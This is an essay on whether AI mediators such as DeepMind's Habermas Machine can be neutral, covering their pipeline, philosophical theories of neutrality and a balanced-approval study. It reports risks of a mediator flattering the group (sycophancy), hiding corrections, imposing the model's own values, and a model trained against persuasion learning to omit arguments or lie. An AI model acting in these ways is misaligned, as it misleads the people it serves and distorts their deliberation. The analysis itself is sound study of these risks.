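# Can an AI Mediator Be Neutral?

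## How an AI mediator works

An AI mediator takes in group members' views on a disputed question and writes statements for the group to accept, criticise or reject. It is built on a large language model (LLM), an AI system trained on large amounts of text to interpret and produce language. Researchers have proposed AI mediators for citizens' assemblies and online debate and, more speculatively, for negotiations over the wording of laws and international agreements.

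AI mediators draw on the long-established role of the human mediator, a third party who helps people in a dispute find terms they can all accept. Unlike a judge or an arbitrator, a mediator cannot impose an outcome, so much of the job is listening, restating one side's position in words the other can tolerate, and proposing draft terms. Either side can walk away, and probably will if it believes the mediator favours the other.

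Some mediators keep everyone in one room. Others practise caucus mediation, in which each party speaks to the mediator in private and the mediator carries proposals between them. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) argues that when an AI mediates in this way, people feel less pressure to give socially acceptable answers because they never face each other, and they can share their views anonymously. They also lose much of the chance to build trust. Caucus mediation makes a lack of neutrality harder to detect, because participants learn what the others think from the mediator and so would find it hard to spot a slanted summary.

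### The Habermas Machine on one question

The best-studied AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, is a caucus mediator. Researchers at Google DeepMind built it and named it after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher of public reasoning. They tested it with 5,734 participants, who preferred its statements to those of human mediators (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, *Science*, October 2024). According to a summary by the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, they did so in 56% of cases.

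One question in the study was whether the United Kingdom should lower the voting age to 16. The following example uses the study's real procedure, with five invented people and their answers. Asha is in favour because 16-year-olds can work and pay tax. Dev is in favour if schools teach politics first. Ben is against because he expects parents to steer their children's votes, and Carol is against because she thinks adult rights should all begin at 18. Ellen writes mostly about low turnout and doesn't clearly take a side. Each person types a short paragraph without talking to the others.

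The first component, the generative model, receives the question together with all five paragraphs and produces candidate statements, the drafts among which the mediator will choose. It produced sixteen at a time in the 2024 system, as Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, describe it, though nothing in the design fixes that number. Three of the sixteen might run as follows:

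- Lower: "We support votes at 16, provided that schools teach politics first."
- Keep: "We believe the voting age should stay at 18, with better political education before then."
- Split: "We agree that schools should prepare young people to vote. We disagree about whether 16 is old enough."

The second component is the reward model, which predicts how much a given participant would approve of a given statement. It takes one person's paragraph and one draft and returns a number. Sorting the numbers for Asha gives a predicted ranking for Asha, and so on round the group. At this point nobody has voted; the ballots are all forecasts. Let them be these:

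| Participant | Predicted first | Predicted second | Predicted third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Lower | Split | Keep |
| Dev | Lower | Split | Keep |
| Ben | Keep | Split | Lower |
| Carol | Keep | Split | Lower |
| Ellen | Split | Keep | Lower |

An aggregation rule then turns the rankings into one winner. The Habermas Machine uses the Schulze method, which compares the drafts two at a time and always selects a draft that beats all the others, if there is one. Here Split wins, although only one person ranked it first, because it beats both Lower and Keep by three to two. Ben, Carol and Ellen prefer it to Lower, and Asha, Dev and Ellen prefer it to Keep.

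In a group of five, a single wrong prediction can change which statement wins. If the reward model wrongly predicts from Ellen's vague paragraph that she would rank Keep above Split, and nothing else changes, Keep beats both rivals by three to two. The group then receives a statement that favors the view of Ben and Carol instead of one that records the disagreement.

The system runs this simulated election four times, each time with new drafts, to produce four finalists. The participants then see drafts for the first time and rank the four finalists. The Schulze method again picks a winner, this time from real rankings, and the mediator offers the winning draft as the first group statement, a text meant to express what the group shares. The system therefore eliminates about sixty of the sixty-four drafts using only predictions of how participants would rank them.

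The participants then write critiques, again in private. Ben might complain that the statement ignores his point about parents. The generative model uses the critiques, the original opinions and the first winner to draft revised statements, and prediction and voting again select one. Finally, the participants choose between the first winner and the revised statement. The whole process took about fifteen minutes per question. The 2024 experiments stopped after one round of critique, but a group could do as many rounds as it liked.

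### What the components learned from

Both components began as copies of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind language model that is small and dated by 2026 standards. Before further training, Chinchilla only predicted the next word of a text. One copy then learned to write drafts and the other to predict people's opinions, each from a different part of a large body of human feedback.

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022) give the fullest account of the method in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, which describes an earlier version of the system. They began with 152 questions written by hand, mostly about British policy, and had an LLM produce 3,500 similar ones. They discarded questions likely to attract extremist or discriminatory answers, which left 2,922. Small groups of participants wrote opinions on these questions, then scored draft statements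 from 1 to 7, separately for quality and agreement.

Bakker and colleagues trained the generative model, which writes the drafts, on statements with an average quality score of 6 or more. They did not filter by agreement, because they wanted drafts that took a range of stances. They used the agreement scores for the reward model instead. Each person had scored six statements, which makes fifteen possible pairs. After removing ties and unreliable raters, the researchers trained the reward model to predict which statement in a pair a person would prefer, given that person's written opinion. The reward model therefore receives one opinion at a time, unlike the generative model, which receives them all.

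The 2024 system kept this division of labour. Its reward model learned from participants' rankings, and its generative model learned from statements that participants had rated highly. But it combined the forecasts differently. The 2022 version fed predicted scores into a formula, which was a plain average in the main experiments. An average assumes that Asha's "6" and Ben's "6" measure the same thing, an assumption that Tessler and colleagues call questionable in their 2026 paper. Averaging can also reward people who exaggerate. The 2024 system used rankings, which avoid the assumption but don't show how strongly people feel.

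The researchers tested the system by removing parts of it. The simulated election, which combines prediction and voting, contributed more than the drafting to high endorsement, meaning participants' ratings of how far they agreed with a statement. Specialised training also helped the small Chinchilla reward model predict people's rankings better than a much larger general-purpose LLM of the time, though it may not outperform the models of late 2026. However, the reward model was trained to predict what people approve of using only data from 2,110 British volunteers on a crowd-sourcing platform, and people over 65 were underrepresented.

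### Two senses of common ground

The designers describe the machine's purpose as finding common ground, which can mean two different things. It can mean a position that everyone accepts, such as "We believe that schools should teach politics before pupils reach voting age," if all five people in the group would endorse it. It can also mean a shared account of the disagreement, such as "We agree that young people deserve a say in politics, and we disagree about whether they should have a vote at 16." People on both sides can endorse the second statement without changing their minds about the vote.

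Both count as common ground under the definition that Tessler and colleagues borrow from linguistics, which covers propositions that people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily holding them as deep beliefs. In practice, the 2024 experiments aimed at the first sense, with statements that declared shared values in the first person plural. The vocabulary also changed, as Palomo Hernández observed in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* (2025). The early papers described producing "consensus", and "common ground" came with the public presentation of the machine.

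A statement of shared belief can claim agreement that does not exist. A map of the disagreement is less likely to do this, but it can still misidentify where the sides disagree or present one side's reasons in better prose than the other's. In both cases, the designers intend the text as a non-binding proposal, which the group may revise or reject.

### Two threats and four points of entry

A group statement can contain many kinds of error, such as factual mistakes. Two kinds particularly affect its neutrality, and they push the statement in different directions.

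Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell its audience what it wants to hear, even when that is inaccurate or unfair. A mediator's audience is the group, or whichever part of it decides the vote. Suppose most of the five believe nobody in Britain can vote at 16, although 16-year-olds can vote in Scottish Parliament elections. The mediator would be sycophantic if its statement repeated this mistake because correcting it would lose approval, or left out Ben's worry about parents because three of the other four find it irritating.

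Value imposition occurs when a group's statement includes preferences that come from the model or its makers rather than the group. If none of the five mentioned lowering the age in stages, but the statement recommends a trial in local elections because texts of that kind are common in the model's training data, then the recommendation came from the model. This can be hard to detect because the group may well like the recommendation. A vote will catch an added preference that people dislike, but not one that reads smoothly and that nobody thinks to question.

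It can be hard to tell from a finished statement whether either thing has happened. Bakker and colleagues give a randomly chosen example from their results on divisive questions, in which three people say whether Britain should lower its speed limits. One says yes, citing pollution and road deaths. Another thinks the limits are mainly fine. The third would keep the higher limits but wants some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. So two of the three want at least some limits to come down. The group statement says that speed limits are "currently appropriate", calls for stricter enforcement near schools, and adds that drivers need more education about the effects of speed, which nobody had proposed. The education clause may be a fair compromise that keeps the first person's reasons but drops the conclusion, or it may be a stock phrase of policy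 writing.

Both threats can enter at any of four steps: drafting the candidates, predicting who will approve, choosing a winner and revising it.

Drafting limits every later step, because the group cannot vote for a statement that the model never wrote. The 2024 system prevented exact duplicates but had no mechanism for making the drafts representative of the group. At the prediction step, the reward model has to predict what Ellen thinks about the voting age from a paragraph about turnout, and it fills in whatever she left unsaid from patterns among the people in its training data. It scores statements only on predicted approval, so it doesn't penalize a false statement that people would like. The makers of the system also pick the rule for choosing a winner, and a different rule can produce a different winner from the same ballots. The group can object during revision, but the model determines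 how much of each critique goes into the new text, so the leanings of the first round can affect the revision too.

Two of the machine's designers, Michael Henry Tessler and Michiel Bakker, acknowledged much of this at an event in Boston in February 2025. According to the GovLab's report of the event, *The Peacemaking Machine* (2025), they accepted that such a system could put majority opinions first and marginalise the minority, and that bias can come from the training data or the deliberation process.

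In newer designs, value imposition could also happen before the other four points, when participants' opinions are written and the mediator has not yet drafted anything. On Habermolt, a public platform in use by May 2026, people can have an AI agent write their opinions. The agent interviews its user, stores what it learns and then takes part in deliberations while the user is away. In *Habermolt*, Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) measured how similar the opinions within a deliberation were to one another, on a scale where 1 means identical in direction. Opinions that agents wrote unattended averaged 0.745, against 0.649 where the agent had first interviewed its user about the topic. The size of the gap is uncertain, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews and the people who completed one may differ from those who did not. In the most extreme deliberation, however, 36 of 54 unattended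 opinions opened with the same phrase, which looks much more like one model's habit than a coincidence among users.

### The designers' claim to fairness

The case for the Habermas Machine as a fair mediator has two parts. The first is that it holds an election in which every predicted vote counts equally, so the result would not change if Asha and Carol swapped ballots. A chatbot that is simply told to summarise five opinions offers no such assurance, because nobody can see how it weighed them. Tessler and colleagues describe the machine's aggregation rule as a transparent lever. Anyone can inspect it, and a group with a different idea of fairness could replace it, for instance with a rule that gives a minority more weight.

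The mediator also has no stake in the outcome. A human mediating a debate about the voting age will have views on it and may have sixteen-year-old children. Bakker and colleagues say they trained their model only to produce statements from what the group had written, not to hold a particular opinion or persuade anyone of it. By 2024 the designers were claiming that the machine could "overcome the potential for mediator bias", which Palomo Hernández quotes with some scepticism.

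Evidence suggests that the statements depend on what the group writes. In the 2022 study, researchers sometimes left one or two members' opinions out of the input without telling anyone, and those members were more likely to dissent from the result. This would not have happened if the model had produced the same statements whatever the input. The model could still have a smaller bias that shifts every statement slightly, even though it has nothing to gain from the outcome.

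The counting argument also holds only if the predictions are equally good for everyone. Otherwise, giving predicted votes equal weight does not give people equal weight. Tessler and colleagues, who designed the mediator, acknowledge this condition. They compare a poor prediction to a confusing ballot paper, and say poor predictions are most likely for people who struggle to put their views into writing and people who communicate most naturally in non-standard English or in another language.

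## What it would mean for a mediator to be neutral

Giving every predicted vote the same weight is one way of being neutral, but the five people discussing the voting age might not think it is enough. Carol may want only that the mediator apply the same rules to everyone. Asha may reply that she doesn't care how even the rules are if the statements keep favouring 18. Philosophers have argued about this difference since the 1970s, though mostly in debating whether the state can be neutral between its citizens' ideas of how to live.

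### Procedure, aim and effect

The American philosopher John Rawls distinguished three meanings of neutrality. An institution has neutrality of procedure if its defenders can justify it without appealing to moral values, or by appealing only to minimal ones such as impartiality and consistency. It has neutrality of aim if nobody intends it to promote one outlook on life over another. It has neutrality of effect, the most demanding kind, if it doesn't in practice make any outlook more or less popular.

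Neutrality of procedure, aim and effect all have counterparts in AI mediation. The Habermas Machine's designers make a claim about procedure when they cite their vote count, and a claim about aim when they say they didn't train their model to persuade anyone. Neither claim covers effect. Testing that would require checking whether people leave the session with their opinions shifted toward one side.

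Rawls kept only neutrality of aim. He gave up on neutrality of effect, and *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) recounts that he thought it impossible to achieve and futile to pursue, because schools and other institutions always shape the social climate in favor of some ways of life. One of his examples was a religious sect that wants to live apart from modern culture. He would have the state teach the sect's children their civil rights, including the fact that leaving the religion is no crime. The lesson may draw some of them away even though the state doesn't intend it to, and Rawls accepted that with regret. He also didn't claim neutrality of procedure for his own theory of justice, which starts from a moral idea of citizens as free and equal.

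The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* reports that most defenders of a neutral state also mention neutrality of effect only to dismiss it, and cites one philosopher's objection that they do so too quickly. A mediator's effects are easier to measure than a state's, since researchers can ask people what they think before and after a session. But measuring the effects doesn't settle what they should be. If Ben drops his objection because Dev answered it well, the mediation has moved opinion in one direction, though nobody has done anything wrong.

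Neutrality of aim has the opposite weakness, because it permits too much. In *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), Patten imagines legislators who have no view on whether the majority's religion is true, but make it official because they expect this to make the state more respected and effective. Their policy favors one religion even though their aim is neutral. The designers of a mediator could similarly tune it toward the majority's wording purely because majorities decide whether a statement passes.

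Patten's solution is to judge the policy itself, rather than the intention behind it or its effects. Under what he calls neutrality of treatment, the state helps or hinders rival outlooks equally. A mediator meets this standard if its drafts present Carol's reasons as fully as Asha's, and in equally good prose. A reader can check this without knowing what the designers intended or what the group will later believe.

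Even then, people can dispute what counts as equal help. Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher and critic of the neutral state, wrote that neutrality "can be a matter of degree", which would let us call one mediator more neutral than another even if neither is perfectly neutral. But according to Iwasa's *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality* (2010), Raz also argued that the state can neither achieve nor even approximate neutrality between ideas of the good, partly because both helping and not helping can count as neutral. Suppose Ben writes two clumsy lines and Asha writes a polished page. A mediator that improves neither text preserves Asha's advantage, while one that improves only Ben's gives him help that Asha didn't get. Degrees of neutrality are useful only if people agree on the starting point, and here they may not.

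### Human mediators and known bias

The professional literature on mediation also raises doubts about neutrality. In 1991, Sara Cobb and Janet Rifkin questioned whether mediators are neutral in practice. A human mediator acting in good faith still has to decide who speaks first, which remarks to restate and when to cut an argument short, and any of these decisions can help one side. A model makes similar decisions when it picks whose paragraph will frame a draft.

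Andrew Kydd, a political scientist, argued in 2003 that a mediator with a known bias can be more credible than one without. Suppose a mediator warns Carol that the other side will walk out unless she makes a concession. If the mediator only wants an agreement, Carol has reason to suspect a bluff. She has less reason if she knows the mediator shares her view, because an ally would be unlikely to ask her to concede unnecessarily. This argument applies only partly to AI, because it concerns private information about how far an opponent will go, and a mediator that shows everyone the same statement makes few claims of that kind.

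Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that the purpose of neutrality is to maintain legitimacy and trust on both sides. They cite Kydd, as well as Cobb and Rifkin, in support. Kydd's account fits this awkwardly, because he holds that a mediator can sometimes earn trust by being partial. Stray and colleagues concede in a note that neutrality isn't strictly necessary, since an "insider-partial" mediator with close ties to a conflict can sometimes be effective. If the purpose is trust, an openly partial mediator that both sides trusted would be enough, though it is hard to see how one model could be an insider to both.

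### The argument that neutrality is impossible

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) defines political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and gives several separate reasons why no AI system can achieve it. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others.

Fisher and colleagues begin with the paradox that neutrality is itself a value, so anyone who practises it has already sided with tolerance and civility against people who reject them. This is true, but Patten points out that a country that stays neutral between Denmark and Norway only to keep Sweden's friendship is still neutral between them, even though its reason is partial. In the same way, a mediator can be neutral about the voting age without being neutral about whether groups should look for common ground. Fisher and colleagues come close to granting this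 when they allow that some specific forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept the underlying values.

A neutral mediator disadvantages anyone who thinks a question should not go to mediation at all. One American in the study by Stray and colleagues read a balanced answer about school vouchers, which pay private-school fees from taxes, and objected that "there are not two sides of this coin". No mediator can satisfy both that person and someone who wants every side heard.

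Fisher and colleagues also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because the moderate view in the middle is a position like any other. A mediator therefore can't be neutral by splitting the difference. "We support votes at 17" would be a third position, and perhaps one that nobody in the group holds. The argument applies much less to a statement that records who disagrees about what, since such a statement doesn't take a position on the spectrum.

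They also argue that a mediator can't avoid taking sides by doing nothing, because inaction favours the stronger side. A mediator that declines to write anything does leave the existing law in place, which suits people who favour that law. This shows that silence doesn't guarantee neutrality, but it doesn't show that everything a mediator might write is equally partial.

Nobody can be sure of an action's consequences or see into a decision-maker's intentions, so nobody can confirm that a mediator is neutral by either standard. A mediator could still be neutral without anyone being able to prove it. The argument also leaves out neutrality of treatment, which readers can at least inspect in the text.

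The technical reasons are more practical. Training data and the people who rate a model's answers are biased, sometimes because someone wanted to shape the output. Language models also generate their words partly at random, so a model that is neutral on average can be slanted on a given occasion. This matters more for a mediator than for a chatbot, because opposite slants may cancel out over a million conversations, but a group receives only one statement. Fisher and colleagues describe completely removing bias as an unsolved research challenge, a weaker claim than the "impossible" in their title.

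Together, these reasons rule out a mediator that is neutral toward every person in every sense. A mediator could still be neutral between the positions in a particular dispute, in a sense that someone has specified in advance.

Dai and Xiao draw an encouraging comparison with research on fair algorithms. Mathematicians have shown that no algorithm can meet three common definitions of fairness at once, unless it predicts perfectly or the groups it compares have the same underlying rates. But when researchers allowed small deviations and tested 18 real datasets, they found many models that came close to meeting all three definitions. Nobody has shown the same for definitions of neutrality, so this is only an analogy, but it suggests that a conflict between ideals can be milder in practice than in theory.

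### Approximations that a mediator could use

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate neutrality. They had chatbots in mind, and not all eight suit a mediator.

Refusal is the simplest. A mediator that always refused would be useless, but it could reasonably decline to issue a statement when every draft overstates how much the members agree. Avoidance means giving a related answer that doesn't address the question. Their example is a model that, when asked how much of a budget should go to schools, replies that schools serve children between 5 and 18. The mediator's equivalent would be "We believe that voting is important", which would be useless to the group even though all five people could endorse it.

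Reasonable pluralism fits mediation best. It means presenting all the reasonable viewpoints, as a map of the disagreement does. Fisher and colleagues warn that such answers get long, that somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and that setting a weak claim beside a strong one can make them look equally credible. Models can easily produce such answers. When Fisher and colleagues asked GPT-4o, a model from 2024, for political opinions, they classed 99.3% of its answers as pluralistic.

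Another approximation, output transparency, would attach a warning to a slanted text. A mediator could note in its statement that three members of the group favour the statement and two don't, or that one of its proposals didn't come from any member's opinion. The statement would still be slanted, and Fisher and colleagues point to evidence that people can be influenced by a biased model even when they know about the bias.

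Three approximations concern the whole system. Uniform neutrality requires the same treatment whatever the system knows about the user, so a draft should not change because the mediator learns that Ben is retired. A system can meet this requirement and still have a slant, if the slant applies to everyone. Under system transparency, developers publish what they know about a model's leanings and where those leanings come from, perhaps as a "political nutrition label." Reflective neutrality is borrowed from therapists who repeat a patient's thought back without judging it. A caucus mediator could do this in private to check that it had understood each person. It couldn't write the group statement that way, because there is only one statement and the members want different things reflected.

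The last of the eight, neutrality through diversity, relies on many systems with different biases instead of one system with none. A group could use several models with different known leanings to write drafts for the same vote. That would give the group more options, but the result would still depend on which models the organisers chose.

### Maximum equal approval

None of these approximations lets a group decide which of two reasonable drafts is more neutral. Jonathan Stray, a scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, proposed a definition that does in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (2025). Under his definition, an answer is neutral when as many people as possible on each side of a controversy say it fairly includes their perspective, and the same percentage of each side says so. He calls this maximum equal approval and compares it to Wikipedia's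 policy of writing from a "neutral point of view".

Stray first rejects the simpler idea that a neutral AI never changes anyone's mind, though he sees its appeal. In an experiment in early 2024, conversations with several LLMs made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points, although nobody had told the models to persuade. A developer could remove that effect by repeating the experiment and adjusting the model until the conversations no longer changed voting intentions.

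This training penalizes every change of mind, whether the person was tricked or heard a good argument. So if a sound argument would change a user's mind, the model does better in training by leaving it out, arguing against it or lying. Stray compares this to a known problem in robotics: a robot that loses points whenever its surroundings change will learn to avoid causing changes and to stop people from making any.

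An AI mediator trained this way would be worse than useless, because it would have to keep Carol from learning about Scotland's voting age if that might make her reconsider. Stray makes a strong argument against using neutrality of effect as a training target. His argument doesn't show that persuasion by AI is harmless, and he accepts that manipulation and the omission of key facts are unacceptable. Someone therefore has to tell fair persuasion from unfair, but Stray and colleagues say that no standard for doing so is both widely accepted and applicable everywhere. They propose leaving the judgement to the two sides, because they expect people to reject weak versions of their own case and misleading versions of their opponents'.

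### The balanced approval study

Stray and colleagues tested the definition in 2026, by which time the question had become a practical one, since the White House had required "ideologically neutral" AI from government contractors the year before. Their formal version starts with a prompt x and a possible response y. Write s₁(x, y) for the approval that y gets from one side and s₂(x, y) for the approval it gets from the other. Some responses are wasteful, in that another response would please one side more without pleasing the other less. Remove all of those, and what remains is the Pareto frontier, P(x). The most neutral response y* is then the member of the frontier with the least imbalance:

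y* = arg min f(s₁(x, y), s₂(x, y)), over all y in P(x)

Here f is a measure of imbalance, such as the absolute difference |s₁ − s₂|. Along the frontier, one side's approval can rise only if the other's falls, so the frontier crosses the line s₁ = s₂ exactly once if it has no gaps and includes responses that favour each side. The paper's other measures, such as the ratio of the scores or the score of the less satisfied side, all pick the response at that crossing.

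With a small number of real drafts, the measures can lead to different choices. Suppose one draft scores 0.80 and 0.62 with the two sides, and another scores 0.61 and 0.63. Both are on the frontier. Minimizing the absolute difference selects the second draft, which lowers one side's score by 0.19 to raise the other's by 0.01. A rule that maximizes the less satisfied side's score selects the first. Stray and colleagues found that the choice of measure made little difference in their data, but it could easily matter for a mediator with sixteen drafts and a handful of people.

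They chose 20 issues that divide Americans over values, among them abortion, gun control, the death penalty and student debt. For each issue, they picked one survey question to define two sides and took ten prompts from lightly edited Reddit posts, ranging from strongly for to strongly against. Each of the 200 prompts got eight responses. Five were the default answers of GPT 5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, Grok 4.1 and Llama Maverick. GPT 5.4 also wrote the other three, one from each side's perspective and a "balanced" one with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence that acknowledged trade-offs and reasonable disagreement.

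The 7,434 participants, all in the United States, each gave their position on four issues and read one randomly chosen response per issue without knowing where it came from. They rated it on seven statements, including "I approve of this AI response", which produced 208,152 ratings. The researchers converted the answers to a scale on which "strongly disagree" is 0, "agree" is 0.75 and "strongly agree" is 1. These are the average approval scores across all 20 issues:

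| Response | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced (GPT) | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Conservative perspective (GPT) | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Liberal perspective (GPT) | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Claude default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Gemini default | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| GPT default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Llama default | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Grok default | 0.60 | 0.61 |

The balanced response came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other response did so on more than 15%. It was on the frontier for 17 of the 20 issues. Grok's default answers show why equal approval alone is not enough. The two sides rated them almost the same, but on 19 of the 20 issues some other response would have pleased one side more without pleasing the other less.

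People also scored the balanced response only about six points lower, on average, than an answer that took their own side. The drop was larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion and 14% for liberals on moving money from the police to social services. Stray and colleagues attribute drops of this size to people's disapproval of including the other side at all. All kinds of answer, especially default answers, scored lower when the prompt was politically charged.

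On every issue, at least one response scored above 0.60 with both sides. Stray and colleagues call this high approval, which seems generous because 0.60 is nearer to "neither agree nor disagree" than to "agree", and average scores rarely passed 0.70. The finding is better described as broad tolerance with mild approval. But only 4% of the people who read a balanced response gave it very low marks overall, compared with 14% for the one-sided answers.

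The study covers one country and single answers from a chatbot. Participants judged a reply to a stranger's question, which is a lighter commitment than accepting a text written on their behalf that begins "We believe". The winning response was two paragraphs of opposing arguments, so the study is good evidence that people on both sides can accept a fair account of their disagreement, but it provides little evidence about whether they would accept a shared position.

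### One group, two statements

Maximum equal approval can conflict with other reasonable standards even when everyone's ratings are known. Suppose eight people support a measure and two oppose it. Statement X has 90% approval among the supporters and 40% among the opponents, while statement Y has 70% among each. (With so few people, it is easiest to read the percentages as average scores out of 100.)

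| Standard | X | Y | Better statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval over all ten people | 80 | 70 | X |
| Gap between the two sides | 50 | 0 | Y |
| Approval of the less satisfied side | 40 | 70 | Y |

The average for X is (8 × 90 + 2 × 40) / 10, or 80. Moving from X to Y takes 20 points from each supporter and gives 30 to each opponent. There are four times as many supporters, so the group's total falls. Whether that matters depends on whether the mediator owes equal treatment to people or to sides. In this example, the two standards give different results only when supporters make up more than 60% of the group. Below 60%, Y also has the higher average.

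A proportional summary would give four fifths of its space to the supporters' views and one fifth to the opponents', in line with their numbers. It aims for representativeness, which is the extent to which a text contains each person's view, regardless of how much anyone likes the result. The opponents might accept that their fifth was accurate and still reject the summary as a statement of the group's position. Supporters could call it neutral because every person got the same share of the text, while opponents could object that one argument got four times as much space as the other.

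Stray and colleagues defend equal approval partly by appeal to Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that people should choose rules without knowing what place they will have in society. The veil doesn't obviously support Y. Someone who could turn out to be any of the ten people and wants the highest expected approval would choose X, which averages 80. Only someone who wants to protect the worst-off would choose Y. Rawls did want that, so the argument works for people who agree with him on that point, but others can accept the veil and still prefer to maximise the average.

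### Who counts as a side

The example assumed there were two sides. In the voting-age group, the number of sides is less clear. Dev, whose support is conditional, could count as a supporter or as a side of his own. Ellen hasn't picked a side, and the survey in the balanced approval study had two positions per issue, so neither would have fit her well.

Party labels aren't enough to define the sides a mediator should be neutral between. Stray and colleagues found that opinions on labour unions and the death penalty had little to do with the usual divide between liberals and conservatives, and that participants often mixed liberal and conservative answers. These findings support their decision to define sides separately for each issue, but the researchers still chose the issues and the dividing questions by hand.

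They suggest replacing this judgement with a calculation. For a population of n people, the mediator's operator chooses k, the number of positions to represent, and uses a clustering method that guarantees representation to any like-minded group of at least n/k people. The advantage is that a position is included because enough people hold it, whatever an expert thinks of its merits. But the result depends heavily on k. In the group of ten, if k is 2, only a group of five or more is guaranteed representation, so the two opponents could be left out. If k is 5, two people are enough. A mediator could follow the formula exactly and still include or exclude the opponents according to the k its operator picked.

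### When one side has its facts wrong

Equal approval also doesn't show that a statement is true. Stray and colleagues limited their study to questions of value, such as whether to tax carbon emissions, and left out questions of fact, such as whether the climate is changing. They respond to the concern that approved statements could be false by arguing that facts and values are hard to separate, and that people will give lower ratings to false claims from the other side, which should make statements more accurate. They describe this as a hypothesis for future work.

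The hypothesis is plausible when one side holds a false belief and the other knows better, but it fails when both sides make the same error. If both are wrong about the current voting age, for example, a statement that repeats the mistake loses neither side's approval. Even when only one side is wrong, a correction may lower that side's approval, so a mediator that needs equal approval has a reason to leave it out. That would be a milder form of the fault that Stray found in an AI trained never to change minds. How often this happens depends on whether the better-informed side notices the omission and lowers its approval as much as the other side would over the correction.

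One repair is to remove inaccurate drafts first, then look for maximum equal approval among the rest. Somebody must then decide what is accurate, and people who disagree about policy often disagree about which sources to believe. This is a minor problem for a plain matter such as who can vote in Scotland, but judging the accuracy of a forecast of how 16-year-olds would vote might reopen the whole dispute.

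### Whether approval is the right standard

Stray's 2025 definition concerned whether an answer fairly includes a person's view, but the 2026 study mainly reports whether people approve of the answer. Stray and colleagues justify the change by showing that ratings of approval, bias, fairness and inclusion rise and fall together, and that approval is associated with trust and willingness to use the model again. These associations are reassuring if the purpose of neutrality is trust.

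The researchers also found that people rated an answer that took their own side about as fair as a balanced one. Their fairness ratings fell by 2% or less on average when they moved from the one-sided answer to the balanced one. One side's fairness ratings are therefore a poor way to detect bias, and the definition depends on having both sides rate the same text.

It also depends on both sides being equally hard to please. Psychologists have often found that people with strong views see even-handed news coverage as biased against them. If the two opponents in the example took 20 points off any statement that gave the supporters' reasons, Y would score 70 and 50, and a mediator seeking equal approval would have to rewrite it in the opponents' favour, rewarding the less tolerant side. Neutrality of treatment avoids this problem because it compares what the statement does for each side, regardless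 of how much they approve of it. But it needs a judge whom both sides accept.

Critics of formal equality also object that treating parties with unequal power alike keeps the inequality in place. Stray and colleagues reply that the weaker side is often the minority, which equal approval helps, that openly favouring either side would drive the other away, and that people dispute who holds the power. They allow that it may sometimes be right to give one side's approval more weight. Their reply about minorities is the weakest of the three, because a minority can also be the more powerful party. If the eight supporters are tenants who want a limit on rents and the two opponents own the building, equal approval gives the owners extra weight on top of their existing power.

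## How a model's own leanings enter the draft statements

Whichever definition of neutrality a group prefers, the group can apply it only to the statements the mediator presents. If every draft leans towards lowering the voting age, even a fair count will pick a statement that leans that way.

### An unrepresentative set of drafts

Tessler and colleagues' 2024 system blocked only exact duplicates. In their 2026 paper, they propose that the set of drafts should mirror the group, with majority and minority views appearing in proportion to the number of people who hold them. For the voting-age group, about six of the sixteen drafts would lean towards Asha and Dev, six towards Ben and Carol, and about three towards Ellen's concern with turnout. Individual drafts could still lean heavily one way or contain unusual compromises, since the reward model and the vote come afterwards.

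An operator could check the set of drafts with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning and let a computer measure how close two texts are. Comparing each draft with each person's paragraph would show whose views the set neglects. Tessler and colleagues concede that the measure is imperfect, because a good compromise may frame the question in a way that resembles no one's original opinion. Their proposal also treats each person equally rather than each side, so a large majority would get most of the drafts.

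Writing more drafts solves only part of the problem. Suppose the model writes a statement like Split, which records the disagreement, one time in twenty. If the drafts are independent, the chance that sixteen of them include no such statement is 0.95¹⁶, or 44%. For all sixty-four drafts, it is 4%. But if the model always describes Carol's reasons a little less warmly than Asha's, all sixty-four drafts share that flaw, and voting among them can't remove it. As Chooi and colleagues point out, the number of possible statements is enormous and often infinite, so any list of drafts is a tiny sample, and the model's habits determine which statements it includes.

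*Generative Social Choice* (2023), which Tessler and colleagues cite, describes a procedure that could produce a more representative set of draft statements. An LLM predicts how much each participant would value any new statement, much as the Habermas Machine's reward model does, and also writes statements aimed at particular subsets of participants. A voting rule then picks a short list that represents the participants in proportion to their views. In the paper's case study, the procedure reduced the opinions of 100 people to five statements. A mediator would have participants vote on such a list instead of treating it as the final product, as the paper did.

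On Habermolt, the platform where AI agents deliberate for their users, the agents draft the statements instead of a central model. An agent can read everyone's opinions and add a candidate statement if it judges that an important position is missing. Low and colleagues compared the winning statements with those from a system in which one model wrote fifteen deliberately diverse drafts for the agents to rank. Two LLM judges decided, person by person, whether each winner represented that person better than a plain one-step summary did. The live platform's winners beat the summary in 62% of one judge's clear verdicts and 93% of the other's, compared with 24% and 36% for the winners from the single model's drafts.

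The comparison covers ten deliberations and had no human judges, and the agents had built up their list over weeks. Still, it suggests that variety alone doesn't make a ballot representative, since the winners did even worse, at 14% and 23%, when the researchers told the central model to write distinctive minority positions.

### What models do to opinions they edit

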